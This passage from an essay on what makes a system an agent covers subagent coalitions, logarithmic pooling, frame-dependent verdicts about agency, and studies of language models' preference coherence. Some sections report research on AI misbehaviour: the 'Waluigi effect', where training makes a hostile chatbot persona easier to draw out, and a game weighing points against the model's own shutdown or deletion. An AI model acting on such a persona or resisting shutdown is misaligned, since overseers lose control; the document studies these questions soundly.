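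Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide which groups count as agents. Attributing goals to a company helps to predict it, but a crowd in a shopping centre is easier to predict person by person. He is interested in cases where the stance works at two levels at once, and in conflicts between those levels. For instance, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, or it may gain power to act by taking it from them. He wants a theory precise enough to determine when a whole is treating its parts kindly. He thinks active inference comes close, because it represents everything as beliefs, but that nobody has yet done for layered agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation.

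In a commenter's small model of when a group acts as one agent, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing can be the best choice for a player who believes her opponent will otherwise outguess her. But if both players toss, the four possible results are equally likely, and for any goal the pair might have, some fixed pair of choices would do at least as well. Each player therefore shows intent, but the pair does not. If one player always chose heads and the other always chose tails, the pair could be pursuing that result together.

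### Do coalitions collapse into one agent?

The main objection to Wentworth's committee comes from Wentworth himself, who changed his mind after a discussion with a colleague. In an example from *Why Not Subagents*, he and a co-author, David, have to share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. They have a mushroom pizza, and occasionally someone offers to swap it for another kind.

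John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. This may leave them with mushroom when they could have reached pepperoni in two steps. They could instead sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. If they choose the probabilities well, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain. As long as the committee has gaps of this kind in its preferences, it can gain from another contract. Once it has none left, it behaves as if it had a single utility function.

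The argument assumes that the two agree about how likely each offer is, and that they look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. Thornley objected that a committee that looked ahead while trading could accept anchovy to get pepperoni, without filling in its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and Thornley replied that they could use probabilities instead. But choosing the right probabilities for the contract also requires a forecast of the offers. Limited foresight therefore makes it harder for a committee to become a single agent, and also harder for it to do well without becoming one.

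The objection can also be made without vetoes. If the parts reach a deal and no other would be better for both, the deal will either maximise some weighted sum of their utilities or choose at random among agents that do. The man's coin toss is a random choice of this kind, because once the coin has landed he does what one part wants. Ngo replies that such arguments apply to ideal bargaining, whereas real parts can lie about what they want, break the agreement later, or be bribed by outsiders.

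One of Ngo's critics compared a successful coalition to a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of organisms so specialised that swimmers mistake it for a single jellyfish. On this view, natural selection and training turn subagents into components that serve one purpose. The critic also pointed out that a simple chess engine pursues a goal without containing any subagents, so an agent need not be a coalition. Ngo accepts that the division into parts must stop somewhere, perhaps at a part that spends a second picking up a cup and could have a simple utility function. He also expects coalitions and utility maximisers to become alike as they approach perfect planning. Until then, he thinks an agent benefits from a part that can object to a clever plan based on experience, even if that part can't explain what is wrong with the plan.

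### The mathematics of joining

Critics also complain that the theory lacks mathematics, and Ngo agrees that it needs much more. The main progress so far comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, as active inference does, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours. Agent i's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), which matches the way engineers train language models to give high probability to the text they see. Several agents combine into one by logarithmic pooling:

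P(o) = (1/Z) P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another probability distribution, so the whole is the same kind of object as its parts, as Kulveit requires. Replacing a part with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the whole unchanged.

A part benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. Suppose two parts of a person choose where to eat. Both give 90 per cent to the Italian restaurant. One gives 9 per cent to the Indian and 1 per cent to the Thai, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights:

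| How they choose | Italian | Indian | Thai | Average utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | 90% | 9% or 1% | 1% or 9% | −0.36 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |
| Linear pooling (the average) | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |

Logarithmic pooling helps both parts because an outcome keeps its probability only if both support it. Linear pooling is like letting a randomly chosen part decide alone, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never benefit some parts without harming others.

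They also prove that two parts that disagree cannot both gain if there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs. If one part gives the Italian restaurant 90 per cent and the other gives it 60 per cent, pooling must give the first part's favourite less than 90 per cent. With three or more outcomes, both can gain, but some sets of parts cannot all gain, whatever the weights. A part can also gain from joining while one of its own subagents loses, much as a merger can help a department but hurt someone who works in it.

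Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a chatbot to be helpful seems to make it easier to draw out a hostile character. They prove that if training strengthens a helpful persona, keeps overall behaviour nearly the same and does not weaken any similar persona, then an opposing persona must gain weight to compensate. They describe the personas as mathematical components, which need not correspond to anything identifiable in a real network.

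The model has its own version of the triviality problem. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents, so we learn nothing about a system from being able to describe it as a coalition. Requiring every part to gain rules out some of these descriptions, but an observer might still have many to choose from.

Logarithmic pooling also adds up the parts' utilities with fixed weights, the method Ngo found too inflexible. The combined agent differs from an ordinary maximiser only in that it chooses outcomes at random, in proportion to P, instead of always taking the best one. The parts do not lie, make offers or break agreements, so the theorems do not yet cover the markets, auctions and votes that were supposed to set coalitions apart.

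## Where the definitions disagree, and whether agency depends on the observer

Most definitions of agency come with examples that suit them, so applying several definitions to the same simple case makes it easier to see where they disagree.

### Two mice with poor memories

A mouse sees some cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. A screen then hides both sides for a minute before the mouse can choose one. A forgetful mouse forgets where the cheese was 40 per cent of the time and then guesses, so it finds the cheese with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An always-left mouse remembers nothing and turns left every time, so it finds the cheese half the time.

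Whether the forgetful mouse meets the standard of expected-utility theory depends on which information we judge it by. Judged by what it saw, it fails, because it could have found the cheese every time. It passes if we judge it by what it still remembers, since it goes to the cheese when it remembers the location, and when it has forgotten, neither side is more likely to have the cheese. The always-left mouse also passes only by this second, more lenient standard.

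Bounded optimality counts both mice as agents if we treat their memories as part of the machine. No rule would let a mouse find the cheese more than half the time without a memory, or more than 80 per cent of the time with a memory that fails as often as the forgetful mouse's.

MEG for finding the cheese is 0 for the always-left mouse. For the forgetful mouse, it is 0.19 nats if we model the mouse's choice as a response to what it saw. If we model the choice as a response to what the mouse remembers, MEG rises to 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.42 nats, because assuming that the mouse seeks the cheese then lets us predict its choice perfectly when it remembers and correctly predict a random choice when it has forgotten.

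The agent-versus-device test of Orseau and colleagues needs a record of behaviour. Suppose each mouse has ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, and the forgetful mouse succeeds four times on each side. Cheese is the only candidate goal. Averaged over all error rates, the probability that an agent would produce this exact sequence, with eight best moves out of ten, is

1/11 × 1/45 = 1/495,

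where 45 is the number of ways to place two mistakes among ten moves.

A device has some fixed probability of turning left in each situation that it can tell apart, and the test averages over all such probabilities. If it turns one way a times and the other way b times in a situation, the average is a! × b!/(a + b + 1)!. A device that can use the cue faces two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right. The forgetful mouse turned towards the cheese four times and away from it once in each, which gives

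(4! × 1!/6!)² = (1/30)² = 1/900.

A device that cannot use the cue faces only one situation, in which the mouse turned left five times and right five times:

5! × 5!/11! = 1/2,772.

If we start with even odds, the probability that the forgetful mouse is an agent is 900/(900 + 495) = 0.65 when devices can use the cue and 2,772/(2,772 + 495) = 0.85 when they can't.

The always-left mouse makes the best move five times out of ten, so its record has a probability of 1/11 × 1/252 = 1/2,772 under the agent explanation. Under the device explanation, the probability is (5! × 0!/6!)² = 1/36 with the cue and 10! × 0!/11! = 1/11 without it. The probability that this mouse is an agent is therefore 36/2,808, or 1.3 per cent, with the cue and 11/2,783, or 0.4 per cent, without it.

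| Definition | Forgetful mouse | Always-left mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, given what it saw | fails | fails |
| Expected utility, given what it remembers | passes | passes |
| Bounded optimality | passes | passes |
| MEG for cheese, given what it saw | 0.19 | 0 |
| Probability of being an agent, if devices can use the cue | 65% | 1.3% |
| Probability of being an agent, if they can't | 85% | 0.4% |

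On the self-maintenance view, it matters whether the cheese helps to keep the mouse going, which none of these figures measure. A robot mouse with the same record might get nothing from cheese. On Bratman's planning view, what happened during the delay matters. A mouse that decided to go left as soon as it saw the cheese could forget the cheese completely and still succeed, as long as it remembered the decision.

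### What a system saw and what it remembers

Another mouse might have a perfect memory but go the wrong way one time in five. If we judge it by what it remembers, it fails the expected-utility test that the forgetful mouse passes. But the two mice succeed equally often, so an observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour alone cannot show whether something is an agent, because outside constraints can stop a system from doing what it otherwise would. A brain, for example, keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out its intentions.

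Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate poor information from poor choices by examining a language model's internal activity. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps got roughly 70 per cent of the squares right. They showed the approximate positions of the model and the goal but were much less reliable about walls.

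On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The model may resemble the forgetful mouse, often making a reasonable choice from poor information. But an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good by chance, so the figure probably overstates how often this happens. The model's moves also usually fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed map, which suggests that the reconstruction differed somewhat from the map the model was using.

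Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal. This may capture the model's uncertainty, but it also makes any move easier to explain. When they altered the model's activity in a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map, the model's moves did not reliably change. The probe may have found information that the model contains but does not use in that form.

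### Choosing a frame

The probability that the forgetful mouse is an agent rose from 0.65 to 0.85 only because we changed the devices we compared it with. Its behaviour stayed the same. One could object that 0.85 is unfair because only the agent explanation uses the position of the cheese. But one could reply that a simple device has no way to use a cue that disappeared a minute ago.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices like this. They start from the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency, which they divide into four, and argue that each requires a prior choice:

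- Boundary: the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The forgetful mouse raises the same question about memory. If its memory is part of the mouse, the mouse makes mistakes. If its memory is one of the circumstances it has to deal with, the mouse always does the best it can.
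- Source of action: a wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the movement comes from the ball and its operator. Harder cases require a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues accept this about their own test for agents.
- Goal: we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C as wanting exactly that. We need some principle for deciding whether a goal like that is meaningful.
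- Adaptation: the forgetful mouse goes left or right depending on where it saw the cheese, but it never changes its method. It is adaptive if any response to new information counts, and not adaptive if only a change of method does.

Together, these choices form a reference frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and have not yet defined reference frames mathematically.

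Abel and colleagues also claim that the choices are arbitrary, but the argument shows only that we have to make them. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a cell makes its own membrane, so an observer who puts the boundary there is finding it rather than inventing it. The stick is a better example of a boundary that is open to choice. So is a learning program, whose boundary could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.

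The choice of goals has the largest effect on the two mice. Suppose the left side is warmer, so that we also consider "be on the left" as a possible goal and give it the same weight as finding the cheese. The agent explanation now gives the always-left mouse's record a probability of ½ × (1/2,772 + 1/11) = 0.046, compared with 1/36 = 0.028 for devices that can use the cue. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

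| Candidate goals | Can devices use the cue? | Forgetful mouse | Always-left mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | yes | 65% | 1.3% |
| Cheese | no | 85% | 0.4% |
| Cheese or left side | yes | 52% | 62% |
| Cheese or left side | no | 77% | 33% |

If devices can use the cue, adding one reasonable goal makes the always-left mouse look more like an agent than the forgetful one.

More trials do not always make the verdicts agree. After 100 trials of turning left, with the cheese on each side half the time and both goals allowed, the always-left mouse is 93 per cent likely to be an agent if devices can use the cue, but 33 per cent likely if they can't. In the second case, "it wants to be on the left" and "it turns left" predict the moves equally well, and the agent explanation is less likely because half its initial probability was on the cheese goal.

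### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score such as MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their examples are less damaging to MEG than they suggest. In one, a mouse searches for cheese in a place that has none, so wandering at random is as good as any other search. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases, as it is for any goal that the mouse's decisions cannot affect. This seems right, since a room without cheese can't provide evidence that a mouse wants cheese. A score of zero does not show that the mouse has no goal, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers may have tested for the wrong goal, as they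 would have if the always-left mouse were looking for warmth.

It is hard to tell exactly what an agent's goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these, for example by offering white cheese and yellow wax. But the goal could always include another detail that no experiment has tested, such as wanting cheese only on weekdays.

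Competition also makes goals difficult to infer. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, a rival must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but the question of what the mouse's goal is can still have an objective answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system, since systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But one could probably have identified each network's task by giving it examples from both and seeing which it sorted correctly, so the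 result does not show that there was no fact about which task it had learned.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, where researchers could look for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal. This could be a good way to find dangerous behaviour. However, a researcher who calls a system persistent has to say what it is persisting in, which brings back much of the problem of specifying a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

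In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether observers can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour. They define a system coinductively, as something that produces an output, receives an input and then becomes another system of the same kind. The observer in their theory already knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs, so more data would not remove the difficulty.

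Like the motionless lectern, the always-left mouse behaves in the one way that is best for some imagined goal and belief, such as the belief that turning right would ruin its chances forever. The forgetful mouse does not, because it sometimes guesses, and behaviour that involves randomness is never the only best option for any goal. The always-left mouse therefore ranks above the forgetful one, which is the reverse of MEG's ranking when the goal is cheese. Comparing a system only with others that have similar limits can help, as it did with the absent-minded driver, but then we have to choose the limits.

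Giving more weight to simpler explanations would rule out the strange belief attributed to the mouse that always goes left. But this preference for simplicity doesn't come from the behavioural evidence, and what counts as simple depends partly on the language we use to write the explanations.

### The observer's own limits

Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on what the observer can work out. Suppose a scientist has a scanner that shows whether the forgetful mouse still remembers the cheese and, if it doesn't, which way it will guess. She can predict every choice without assuming that the mouse wants anything. A colleague without a scanner does best by assuming that it wants the cheese, and is right 80 per cent of the time. The colleague therefore treats the mouse as an agent, while the scientist can treat it as a mechanism.

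Attributing a goal is especially useful when the observer knows less than the system. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster play another beginner can't predict the next move but can predict who will win. A computer that could simulate the grandmaster's brain would predict both without needing the idea that she is trying to win. The theorems behind expected-utility theory start from a complete set of preferences, and an observer who knew all of them would have no choices left to predict. A bounded observer knows only some of the preferences and uses a utility function to work out the rest.

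Orseau and colleagues accept that their verdict depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can use each kind of explanation. They suggest that the weights given to devices could reflect the observer's computational limits. MEG avoids this dependence on the observer by comparing a goal with random guessing instead of with the best rival explanation, so the scanner does not change the forgetful mouse's score of 0.19. However, a high MEG score does not show that the goal explains more than a simple mechanism would.

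*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett, discusses his example of Martian physicists, to whom we would be as simple as thermostats are to us. The essay concludes that whether something is an agent depends on the observer, but that how well the intentional stance works for a particular observer is an objective fact.

Dennett also thought that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A comparison with physics supports him. Someone who could track every molecule around a helium balloon could predict that it will rise without using the concept of density, but the balloon would still be less dense than the air. An observer's resources can therefore determine whether a concept is useful without determining whether it applies. The comparison is limited, though, because density has an agreed definition that does not mention prediction. If an agent is just something best predicted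 by taking the intentional stance, then whether something is an agent depends partly on the observer's resources.

### Is agency like velocity?

Someone who accepts that agency depends on a frame of reference could still treat it as a matter of fact and measure it, as we do with velocity. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, even though she has no velocity apart from a frame of reference.

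*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach. It states what it counts as outside a system, which features it treats as objects, how far ahead it looks and how the system maintains itself. It compares systems only when these choices match.

The comparison with velocity holds in one important respect, because anyone who uses the same ten trials, goals and devices will calculate the same probability for the forgetful mouse. A measurement can therefore depend on a frame without being subjective. If Rajcic and Søgaard mean that we can learn nothing about the mouse from such measurements, their conclusion is too strong, because the forgetful mouse finds the cheese more often than a mouse that ignores the cue.

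The comparison fails in other respects, because no fixed rule converts one verdict about agency into another. We convert a velocity from the train's frame to the ground's by adding 100 km/h, whoever is walking. But when devices can use the cue, adding "be on the left" as a goal lowers the forgetful mouse's probability from 65 to 52 per cent and raises the always-left mouse's from 1.3 to 62 per cent. We have to go back to the record of trials to calculate the new figures.

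McGregor and colleagues note a similar contrast with expected-utility theory. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries differ only in their zero and unit. But entirely different kinds of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. The mouse that always goes left might be looking for warmth, or it might believe that disaster lies to the right.

Some comparisons of velocity are the same in different frames. If one passenger walks 2 km/h faster than another in the same direction, she does so relative to both the train and the ground. With agency, which of the two mice is more likely to be an agent depends on the frame.

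However, experiments can favour some frames for agency over others, while no frame for velocity is more correct than another. We could start the always-left mouse from the opposite end of the maze, so that the warm side is on its right. If it now turns right, warmth was a goal worth including. If it still turns left, treating it as a simple device predicted its behaviour better. Experiments like this can't rule out every strange combination of goal and belief, but they can show that some frames lead to worse predictions.

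A closer comparison may be the length of a coastline. A shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a greater length. The increase depends on the coast's shape, so one coast can be longer than another when measured with one ruler and shorter when measured with a different one. Geographers can still get objective answers if they agree on a ruler, and some rulers suit a given purpose better than others. Similarly, a claim that the forgetful mouse is 65 per cent likely to be an agent is incomplete unless it specifies the goals and devices being compared.

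## How coherent and goal-directed language models are in tests

If capable systems inevitably become expected-utility maximisers, language models should make more coherent choices as they improve. Researchers can test this more easily on a model than on a person, because they can ask it thousands of questions, each in a new conversation.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose the outcome they preferred from a pair, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear evenly split between the two outcomes.

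They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome a bell-shaped range of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

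These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the largest models, below 1 per cent of triples contained a cycle, compared with the quarter that would result from tossing a coin for each pair. Larger models valued a lottery closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

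The utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, the result does not show that rationality favours one set of values.

The instruction to answer "A" or "B" also hides any gaps in a model's preferences. Given the same instruction, the man with two job offers would have to name one. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, but a model may answer decisively just because it has no way to decline.

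One of their results is evidence against coherence. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a sum by 1 + kt for a delay of t. Suppose k is 0.1 a month. Then $1,050 in a month is worth $955 now, so the model takes $1,000 today. But it prefers $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth $457 and $455 now. If it keeps discounting in the same way, its preference will reverse after a year, and it will take the $1,000. People's preferences often reverse like this too. The hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

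### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the same collection and wrote better and worse versions of each. A ladder of seven versions might describe progressively milder recessions. They kept 100 ladders after checking them for quality, and compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a statement to an outside one should still prefer it after the statement improves, so the share of times the model chooses the statement should never fall as the versions improve.

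Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this standard. The lowest score was 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had received only its initial training. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Sequences that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
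| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning improved the scores of five of the six models, but size did not reliably predict how well a model did. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version, and even with reasoning it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The models did understand the ladders. When they compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average.

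This result conflicts with that of Mazeika and colleagues less than it appears to. A single dip makes a whole sequence fail, so if each of the six steps had an independent 8.3 per cent chance of a dip, only 59.5 per cent of sequences would pass. A dip also creates a cycle only if the share of choices drops from above one half to below it. A model that chooses a statement over the outside statement 90 per cent of the time, and its improved version 85 per cent of the time, still prefers both.

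The test can also be too lenient. A model that always chose the outside statement would pass, because its share would stay at zero. Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its choices changed unusually little along the ladders, so insensitivity may explain some of its success. A share that stayed near one half would also pass, although it would suggest a preferential gap, as with the man who is not swayed by an extra £500.

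Ajayi and colleagues found the most dips on religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But they had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so this explanation is tentative.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found a similar mixture of order and instability when twelve models chose between investment portfolios. The models ranked portfolios almost perfectly transitively and rejected any that offered a lower return for more risk. But changing a portfolio's place in the list, or adding a third that was clearly worse, changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The ranking usually stayed the same unless the model was close to indifferent. This instability could cause some of the dips on the ladders, since a small shift can reverse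 a choice between two options that a model values almost equally.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but the degree varied by developer. This counts against the idea that capable models are converging on a single utility function.

Buchanan and Foster also prove that the standard way a model picks its next word is mathematically identical to choosing by utility with random noise. The result holds for any such model, even one that writes nonsense, so it is another case of the triviality problem. Evidence for stable preferences therefore has to come from the tests of transitivity and of the effects of irrelevant changes.

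### Preferences as incentives

A system's ranking of outcomes matters more for agency if it affects what the system does when it isn't being asked to rank them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' rankings have this effect by offering models their favourite outcomes as prizes. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models on four topics: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. For the first three topics, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular group. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model on every topic.

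The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Zhou and Ackerman told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison they took one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces of work without seeing the prizes. Other comparisons tested whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the work:

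| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Favourite outcome or disliked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models their favourite outcomes as prizes may have had a small effect (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 per cent), but a plea for effort had a far larger one. The plea improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the prizes did not reliably improve it in any.

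An expected-utility maximiser should try harder for a prize it prefers if it thinks better work is more likely to win. The models had room to improve, since pleas for more effort made their work better, and they paid some attention to the prizes, since harmful ones made it worse. But they may not have believed in the sponsor. They may also care more about doing the job than about who benefits, like a translator who works as carefully for a charity she dislikes as for one she supports. Caring about the job would not explain why they held back until someone asked for more effort, unless what they care about is following instructions.

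Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs that might matter to an AI system itself. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at every level. A model that weighed points against the penalty should choose 3 when the penalty is mild and switch as it becomes more severe.

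Mikaelson and colleagues found what they considered meaningful coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4 per cent), though their introduction gives the figure as 8.3 per cent. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

But a model can be coherent without making trade-offs. One that always chose 3 would be perfectly coherent if it cared only about points, as the researchers had told it to. The unstable switching between choices in 45.8 per cent of the combinations is stronger evidence of incoherence.

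### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether very capable systems would fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", or simply "incoherence" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*.

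They used several versions of this formula. In the version with squared errors, an answer is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model chooses A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1) and the correct one is (1, 0), so bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.2, of which variance makes up 0.18. The same calculation for other models gives:

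| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half A, the rest split between B, C and D | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

If a model alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one, the share of its error due to variance equals its accuracy, so its measured "incoherence" can rise as it gets more accurate.

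Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so this might only reflect the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up a larger share of their error.

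This still does not show that long reasoning causes erratic answers, since a model may reason for longer because it is unsure. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* likewise argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

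Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made fewer mistakes on general-knowledge questions of every kind. As model size increased, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The arithmetic above suggests one possible reason. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question has a variance share of zero, while a larger model that gets it right half the time has a share of at least 50 per cent.

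Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error at first, averaging four answers cuts variance to a quarter and its share of the error from 50 to 20 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, but they point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot go back and try again.

In their experiment closest to goal pursuit, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. At least in this very simple task, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

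The other experiments use an answer key or a set of software tests as a proxy for the goal. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes agreement with an answer key from consistency among an agent's own choices. The two mice with poor memories show how much the two can differ. The forgetful mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time wherever it is, so variance makes up 80 per cent of its error. The always-left mouse makes the same mistake whenever the cheese is on the right, so variance makes up none of its error. By this measure, the always-left mouse is perfectly coherent even though it ignores the cheese, and the forgetful mouse is mostly incoherent even though it looks for it. Yet the forgetful mouse passes the expected-utility test if we judge it by what it remembers.

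*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the related complaint that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. The results show that many mistakes on hard questions vary from one attempt to the next. They give weaker support to Hägele and colleagues' prediction that advanced systems will cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal, because a system could have a stable goal and still guess when it doesn't know how to achieve it. Hägele and colleagues also worry that bias would come to dominate if developers trained a very capable model on the wrong objective.

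### Separating effort from ability

A model may do badly because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with the formula

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result that the model's abilities allow. If random towers of blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its abilities would allow an average of 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

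In one task, the model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the tower task.

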